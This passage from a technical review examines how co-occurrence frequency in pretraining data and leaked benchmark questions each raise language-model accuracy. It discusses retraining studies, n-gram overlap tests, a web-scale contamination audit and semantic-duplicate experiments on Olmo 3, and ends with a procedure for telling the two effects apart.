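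The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did poorly on questions with few, so there was little accuracy to lose. This is good evidence that the deleted documents mattered. But they made up about 30 percent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps. No comparison model was trained on C4 with the same amount of unrelated text removed, so part of the drop may come from the smaller corpus.

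Oji and colleagues included that comparison. Their model had 572 million parameters, and each fact had five possible answers, including close alternatives such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

| Change to the Persian training text | Share of tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 46.6% |
| random sentences without the test names removed | 7.8% | 47.2% |
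| sentences with both subject and answer removed | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| all sentences with the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| no Persian training at all | – | 26.0% |

Removing text about the facts lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while removing more than ten times as much unrelated text made no real difference. This supports counting how often the subject and answer occur together. Removing every mention of the subject lowered accuracy further, so a sentence-level count misses some relevant text. In some documents the subject and the answer are probably in neighboring sentences, which a document-level count like the one Wang and colleagues used would include. Other sentences may give only a person's nationality or profession, which helps the model guess, and neither count would include them.

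In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed for retraining by repeating only a short part of it. They identified facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters learned between two early checkpoints. They then returned to the first checkpoint, replaced the documents that contained both the subject and the answer, and repeated the same 150 to 500 training steps. The replaced documents made up 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the text in those steps.

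Accuracy on the facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for the type of fact. Documents from before the first checkpoint stayed in the training data, which may explain some of the remaining accuracy. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, 17 to 44 percent of the total, the models did not learn the facts at all, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Moving documents with both names earlier in training helped the models learn facts sooner.

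Rerunning the original training on the same data also gave somewhat different results, which the researchers attribute to how the work is divided among processors. They therefore repeated each condition three to five times and compared averages. A single retrained model, like the one in the 2022 study, can't show how much of a difference comes from this noise.

For multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest for each question. On the MMLU questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had just learned, accuracy fell from 85 to 47 percent, but only to 57 percent when they chose the documents with an embedding model. Replacing the documents BM25 chose had the larger effect on all three tests and at both model sizes. Chang and colleagues also found that passages chosen by word matching changed predictions more than passages chosen by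 embeddings, so word matching seems to find useful documents better than one would expect from such a crude method.

Replacing whole documents changes much more than one co-occurrence. In a third experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, for example from "he" to "she". This made the models less likely to resolve pronouns by gender stereotype. Because the rest of each document stayed the same, this is their cleanest evidence that a co-occurrence affects model behavior, although it concerns bias rather than facts.

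### Retraining without the influential sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, combined influence estimates with retraining. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena with models of about 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction, selected the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5 percent of the corpus), and trained new models without them.

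Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true of every phenomenon and all five starting models, with a median extra loss of about 12 points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing the selected sentences. Removing the sentences selected for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, which shows that the sentences were specific to their phenomenon.

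This is the best evidence so far that influence estimates can find text that matters but word matching misses. It comes from very small models that read the corpus 40 times, so it may not hold for large models that read most text once. The largest losses were also mostly on phenomena the models had barely learned. Still, a search for examples of the construction would have missed most of the text the estimates ranked highest. Sentences containing the construction made up at most 34 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the whole corpus for one phenomenon, and under 19 percent for the other 14.

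## Telling leaked test questions from frequent material

A model may do well on a test question because the question itself was in its training data, or because the data contains a lot of text about the same subject. The first case is contamination, whether the copy is exact or reworded. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes its worst form, in which a developer trains a model on a benchmark's test questions and then evaluates it on the same questions. The second case is a frequency effect, in which the model does better on questions whose words, facts or type of problem are common in its training data, even if the data contains no copy of the question.

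Leaked test questions and frequent material both raise n-gram counts. In the earlier example with invented counts, "capital of Austria" and "Danube" appeared together in 1,800 documents. Suppose the test question is "Which river flows through the capital of Austria?" and the corpus gains another 200 documents.

| Added documents | Documents with both phrases | Copies of the whole question |
|---|---|---|
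| none | 1,800 | 0 |
| 200 travel articles about Vienna and its river | 2,000 | 0 |
| 200 copies of a quiz page with the question and answer | 2,000 | 200 |

Researchers who relate accuracy to pair counts would treat the travel articles and the quiz pages alike. They can distinguish the two corpora only by searching for the whole question. The difference matters because a model trained on the travel articles has learned some geography, while one trained on the quiz pages may have learned only how to answer this question.

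### Overlap tests

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching for long exact matches, but they disagree about what counts as one. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) describe the main tests in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. For GPT-3, OpenAI removed punctuation and capital letters and flagged any question that shared at least one n-gram with the training data, with n ranging from 8 to 13 depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for three random 50-character strings from each question. For PaLM, Google flagged a question if more than 70 percent of its 8-grams occurred in the training data.

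The river question has eight words and 49 characters, so it contains no 13-gram and no 50-character string. A search for either could miss all 200 copies unless it also included the answer or other text around the question. With longer questions, a single match may be only a stock phrase. "Which of the following statements best describes the relationship between the two variables" is a 13-gram that could begin hundreds of unrelated exam questions.

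For their audit of web text with infini-gram mini, the search engine based on the FM-index, Xu and colleagues used a share instead of a single match. They took every 50-character string that starts at a new word of the test item and calculated

η = (strings that occur in the corpus) / (all strings in the item).

An item is "clean" if η is below 20 percent, "suspicious" from 20 to 80 percent, and "dirty" at 80 percent or more. Meta had used the same cut-offs for Llama 2.

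Suppose an exam question has 40 such strings. If only a stock phrase covering five of them occurs in the corpus, η is 12.5 percent and the question is classified as clean. If the corpus contains the whole question with one word changed in the middle, the search misses the nine or so strings that include that word and finds about 31, so η is 78 percent and the question is classified as only suspicious. The dirty category therefore consists mostly of nearly exact copies.

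### The infini-gram mini audit

Xu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 test items from each, and found more than trivial contamination in 12 of them. The table gives the share of dirty items for some of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
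| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The DCLM-baseline column matters most for research on open models, because most of OLMo 2's pretraining text comes from that collection. Results from a single crawl can be erratic. For SQuAD, 2.7 percent of items were dirty in one crawl and 33 percent in the next.

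The 40 percent figure for SQuAD is less serious than the figures for MMLU and ARC. Xu and colleagues searched for the questions themselves in MMLU and ARC, but for reading tests such as SQuAD they searched for the passage instead. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and the test shows them to the model anyway. Having seen a passage before may help a model read it, but that doesn't mean the model has seen the questions.

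They also had a language model read the matching documents and sort the dirty items by whether the answer was there too.

| What the corpus contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| question and answer, as in the test | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
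| unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The last row mainly involves very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" tests common sense, but it matched a line in unrelated dialogue. The first row may be somewhat too high because it covers all the benchmarks, including SQuAD, where the answer is always a phrase from the passage and so appears in any copy of it.

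Some leaks have innocent causes. Competition problems such as those in AIME were on the web before anyone made them into a benchmark, and research papers and blogs quote test questions as examples. The audit did not measure whether models score higher on the contaminated questions.

### The check by Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues checked for 8-grams and 14-grams shared between their test sets and the Pile, and concluded that none of the test sets had leaked into it. They credit the method to the GPT-3 paper and give no figures.

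For MMLU, this is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found 13.2 percent of the test questions almost in full in the Pile. A 50-character string holds about eight words, so a question with at least 80 percent of its 50-character strings in the Pile would almost always share an 8-gram with the Pile. Wang and colleagues may have removed the overlapping questions without reporting how many, or their search may have missed them.

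A leaked question adds to the count of every phrase pair it contains and can make the model more confident of the answer. Leaks could therefore explain part of the link between pair counts and accuracy on MMLU. GSM8K is probably unaffected, since the audit found no dirty GSM8K questions in the Pile. The audit's 24 benchmarks did not include TriviaQA, on which distributional memorization was strongest, but repeating the check on it with a public index would take little work.

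### How the choice of test changes the estimated gain

Singh and colleagues judge an overlap test by how much the questions it flags raise a model's score. If those questions gave the model an unfair advantage, it should do worse on the rest. They define the estimated performance gain as the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the questions the test does not flag.

Researchers compared four measures of overlap on 13 benchmarks, using four models from Meta's Llama 1 family and three Pythia models. A 40-token question might contain two separate 8-token stretches that occur on different web pages.

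| Measure | Score for this question |
|---|---|
| share of the question's 8-grams that occur in the corpus | 2/33 = 0.06 |
| share of its tokens that are in any match | 16/40 = 0.40 |
| the same, but allowing a few mismatched tokens | 0.40 or more |
| share of its tokens that are in the longest match | 8/40 = 0.20 |

The last measure, new in their study, worked best. It showed a statistically significant gain for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, against 33 to 37 for the others. It was also the only one to show any gain on GSM8K and two other tests of mathematics and programming. The other measures add up unrelated fragments such as "to make every square inch of the", which appears in word problems and on many other pages.

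Short matches were worth counting, as were phrases that occurred only once in the corpus. On PIQA, 68 percent of the questions contained an 8-token match with the Llama corpus, but only 34 percent contained a 10-token match, and the questions that the longer length missed also had higher scores. The estimated gain from contamination for the largest Llama model was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The Pythia models gained about 2 to 8 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination because their tests were too strict.

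Some of these gains probably arise because the questions cover common facts. The calculation assumes that flagged and clean questions would be equally easy without the overlap, but questions about common facts are both easier and more likely to match text in the pretraining data. A hypothetical example with 400 questions shows how much this can matter.

| | Copied questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
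| Common facts | 72 of 80 correct | 80 of 100 correct |
| Rare facts | 12 of 20 correct | 60 of 200 correct |
| All | 84 of 100 correct | 140 of 300 correct |

The model scores 56 percent on the whole test and 46.7 percent on the clean part, so the estimated gain from the leak is 9.3 points. But without the copies, the model would presumably have correctly answered 80 percent of the copied questions about common facts and 30 percent of those about rare facts, or 70 percent of the copied questions overall. Its score on the whole test would then have been 52.5 percent, so the leak added only 3.5 points. The other 5.8 points come from the large share of common facts among the copied questions.

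HellaSwag is probably a real case. Singh and colleagues found substantial overlap between HellaSwag and the Pile, while Xu and colleagues found no dirty items. Both can be right, because a question with one 8-token match has far less than 80 percent of its text covered. In HellaSwag, a model picks the ending it assigns the highest probability, so a familiar phrase in the right ending helps even if it comes from an unrelated page. Singh and colleagues doubt that such matches should count as contamination. Ruzzetti and colleagues measured almost the same thing with 7-grams and called it popularity.

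For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues also chose the cut-off that made the gain largest relative to its standard error. Picking the best of many cut-offs tends to exaggerate the result. They acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and that an unsuitable measure could simply pick out easy questions.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

None of these tests can find a completely reworded question. To find such semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and their 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. They examined up to 100 similar passages per test problem from each of five datasets. One language model judged each pair of problem and passage, and a stronger model checked the pairs that the first had flagged.

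They report at least one duplicate for 76 percent of the CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP. The best single filter, the 50-character test from GPT-4, would have removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together would have removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent.

The paper calls its prevalence figures lower bounds because so little of the pretraining data was searched. That is too confident for CodeForces, where each problem had up to 500 pairs and even rare mistakes by the judges add up. If the judges wrongly accepted 0.3 percent of pairs, about 78 percent of problems would have at least one "duplicate" even if no real ones existed. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates, and the paper gives no error rate for the two judges together. It is safer to use the share of problems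 whose closest match was a duplicate, which was 28 percent for CodeForces and about 90 percent for MBPP.

The definition is also broad, since a passage counts if it states the same task or a more general one, or supplies the key idea for the solution. The MBPP exercises are so basic that almost any Python course would contain duplicates of many of them.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant model further on duplicates of one half (the seen items), then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark that requires similar skills. The training answers included step-by-step reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

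MuSR is a collection of reasoning problems told as long stories. Only its 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects, were used. ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles. The controls were a set of detective puzzles for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no further training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
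| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic, no further training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28–39% | 28–37% | 49–51% |
| MBPP, no further training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

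On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. The model therefore learned mostly how to solve this kind of mystery and very little about individual ones. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gains extended to new items from the same benchmark but not to the control, a set of detective puzzles. The control is weak evidence, however, because the model scored close to chance on it before and after, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement.

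Training on passages that were similar to MuSR items but not duplicates barely changed the score, so the researchers conclude that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains. But those passages came from the Olmo 3 corpus, where the search had found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. A better control would have been new mysteries from the same generator, with the same kind of answers. If training on those had raised the score as much as training on duplicates did, duplication would not be the cause.

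ZebraLogic is an exception in two ways. Reworded puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Also, the model had already trained on many of the supposedly unseen puzzles because of the leak in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. That leak probably had a modest effect on Olmo 3's own score, which rose from 18 to 28.4 percent in a training stage without duplicates and then to 32.9 percent in the stage that included them.

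Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval by almost 12 points, more than on MBPP itself, which is evidence against shallow generalization. The difference is only a little over twice its standard error, but it suggests that varied solutions to simple exercises taught the model some general Python skills. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half of MBPP and by only 2 on the unseen half, which is consistent with the model memorizing answers.

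Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a lower rate of duplicates. From the MBPP results, they estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test item. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at that rate and trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on it. Compared with training without duplicates, ten passes over this data raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points on the seen half and 10 to 11 points on the unseen half. For Olmo 3, the gain on unseen items appeared only after the fifth pass, partly because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell.

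In the experiment, four duplicates of each of the 125 seen mysteries make up 5 percent of the training examples, but the real corpus seems to contain none. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on that many duplicates, not how much Olmo 3's actual MuSR score is inflated.

### Word frequencies with the overlap removed

Ruling out leaks is also necessary for studies of frequency. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, asked how well simple word frequencies predict which corpus is best for which test. Their measure is the unigram cross-entropy,

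UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the test and P(w) its frequency in the corpus. Suppose a test consists of two words, each used half the time. If they make up 1/4 and 1/8 of a corpus, the UCE is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 bits. If they make up only 1/8 and 1/32, it is 4 bits. A lower value means that the test's words are more common in the corpus.

Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different corpora. Across ten benchmarks, models scored higher when their training corpus had a lower UCE for the test. Among the largest models, the one trained on educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) did best on science questions, but the one trained on the general web corpus C4 did best on HellaSwag.

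They then changed the word frequencies within one corpus by keeping only the 20 percent of documents whose words best matched seven target tests. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text from DCLM averaged 62.5 percent accuracy on those tests, compared with 58.9 percent when trained on a random selection of documents. Average accuracy on four other tests was about 46 percent with either selection.

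A filter that favors the vocabulary of a test might also favor pages that contain its questions. Kim and colleagues checked this in three ways:

- They searched for shared 13-grams in a sample of up to a million documents from each corpus. For nine of 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 percent of the items had a match.
- They removed the test items that a 13-gram scan had flagged and recalculated the scores. The filter's advantage changed by at most 0.05 points.
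- They removed the flagged documents from DCLM, applied the filter again and retrained the model. The advantage was 3.40 points, compared with 4.13 in the original run with the same random seed.

The first check is weak because a sample of a million documents will miss nearly every question that occurs only a few times in DCLM-baseline, which has 2.9 billion documents. The check found matches for 0.08 percent of ARC-Challenge items in DCLM, whereas Xu and colleagues searched all of DCLM-baseline and classified 32.6 percent as dirty. Kim and colleagues do not rule out that leaks contributed to the results on MMLU and SciQ, where the corpus with the most matches also gave the highest scores.

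The retraining is much better evidence, since most of the advantage remained afterward. The loss of 0.73 points could be due to leaks, but it is not much larger than the usual variation between training runs, and there was only one run. Any reworded questions would have stayed in the data in all three checks.

### A procedure for separating the two effects

These studies suggest the following steps:

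1. Search all stages of the training data for each test question. Use the longest match as well as a share of matching strings, and look for reworded copies with embeddings or a soft search such as SoftMatcha 2. Read some of the matches and note whether they include the answer.
2. Set aside matches that would exist without a leak, such as stock phrases and passages that the test supplies to the model.
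3. Recount the relevant phrases without the documents that contain copies. Otherwise the leaks remain part of the frequency count.
4. Compare copied and uncopied questions with similar counts. The gap between them estimates the effect of the leak, and the trend among uncopied questions estimates the frequency effect.
5. Write new questions about the same facts or of the same type. Common material should help with old and new questions alike, while a memorized question has an advantage only in its original form.
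6. If possible, retrain without the copies, and compare the result with several models trained after the removal of an equal amount of other text.

Published studies skip the fourth step more often than any other. The step is also limited, because copied questions may differ from others in ways that phrase counts don't capture. The fifth step avoids this problem but takes more work, since the new questions have to be as hard as the old ones.

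Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *MixtureVitae*. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 53 percent on GSM8K, while models of the same design trained for as long on other corpora scored 2 to 6 percent. Such a gap raises the suspicion of a leak. They searched their corpus for 13-grams from the test problems, excluding any that also occur in GSM8K's training problems, which they had deliberately included in the corpus. They found matches for 84 of the 1,319 test problems. With those 84 removed, the model scored 54 percent.

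On MBPP, a third of the problems had a match, but the score was 38 percent with or without them. Nguyen and colleagues call such matches in code "source overlap", since large code collections naturally contain snippets of common exercises. For MMLU, they retrained the model without three parts of the corpus, which contained 90 percent of the documents with matches, and accuracy stayed about the same.

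In another experiment, with shorter training runs, leaving out all the instruction and mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score from 47 to 3 percent. The model needed a large amount of training on mathematical problems, but apparently not copies of the test. The scan could not detect reworded test problems, so the training data may have contained some.

### Common problem types

Whether practice on similar problems counts as leakage or ordinary learning depends on what the score is supposed to show. A pupil who has worked through hundreds of word problems has learned to solve them, which isn't cheating. But the practice matters if a developer presents a model's score on such problems as evidence of general reasoning ability.

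The design with two halves and a control benchmark offers a way to decide.

| What the model has learned | Seen items | New items from the same benchmark | Related benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers to particular items | better | no change | no change |
| how to solve this benchmark's kind of problem | better | better | no change |
| a broader skill | better | better | better |

Exact copies of MBPP problems fit the first row, the MuSR results seem to fit the second, and the reworded MBPP solutions fit the third. Only the first row is leakage in the strict sense. *CoreEval* (2025) makes a similar distinction using eight models deliberately trained on test questions. One of its measures reflects both better understanding of the task and memorized test items, and the other is meant to isolate the effect of having seen the test.

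The second row is the disputed one. Spiesberger and colleagues regard it as a distortion because readers take a benchmark score as a sign of wider ability. They also mention the objection that a model trained on every common kind of task may be just as useful even if it generalizes poorly beyond them. That is a reasonable defense of the model, but it doesn't show that the model's score measures reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

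Changing the details of a word problem is a workable way to test whether a model has memorized it. If the model correctly answers that a grocer has 245 apples left but fails when the numbers change, it has memorized the item. If it also solves versions with new numbers and an extra step, it has learned a method, even if its training data contained many similar problems. Some MBPP exercises have no such details to change. A program that flattens one nested list flattens any nested list, so a "duplicate" of that exercise in the training data teaches the general method.

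Facts are different, because a model has to have read them somewhere. Singh and colleagues would count a verbatim copy of the test question as contamination, but not other text that expresses the same fact. On that view, the 200 quiz pages are a leak but the 200 travel articles are not, even if the model gives the same answer with the same confidence after reading either.
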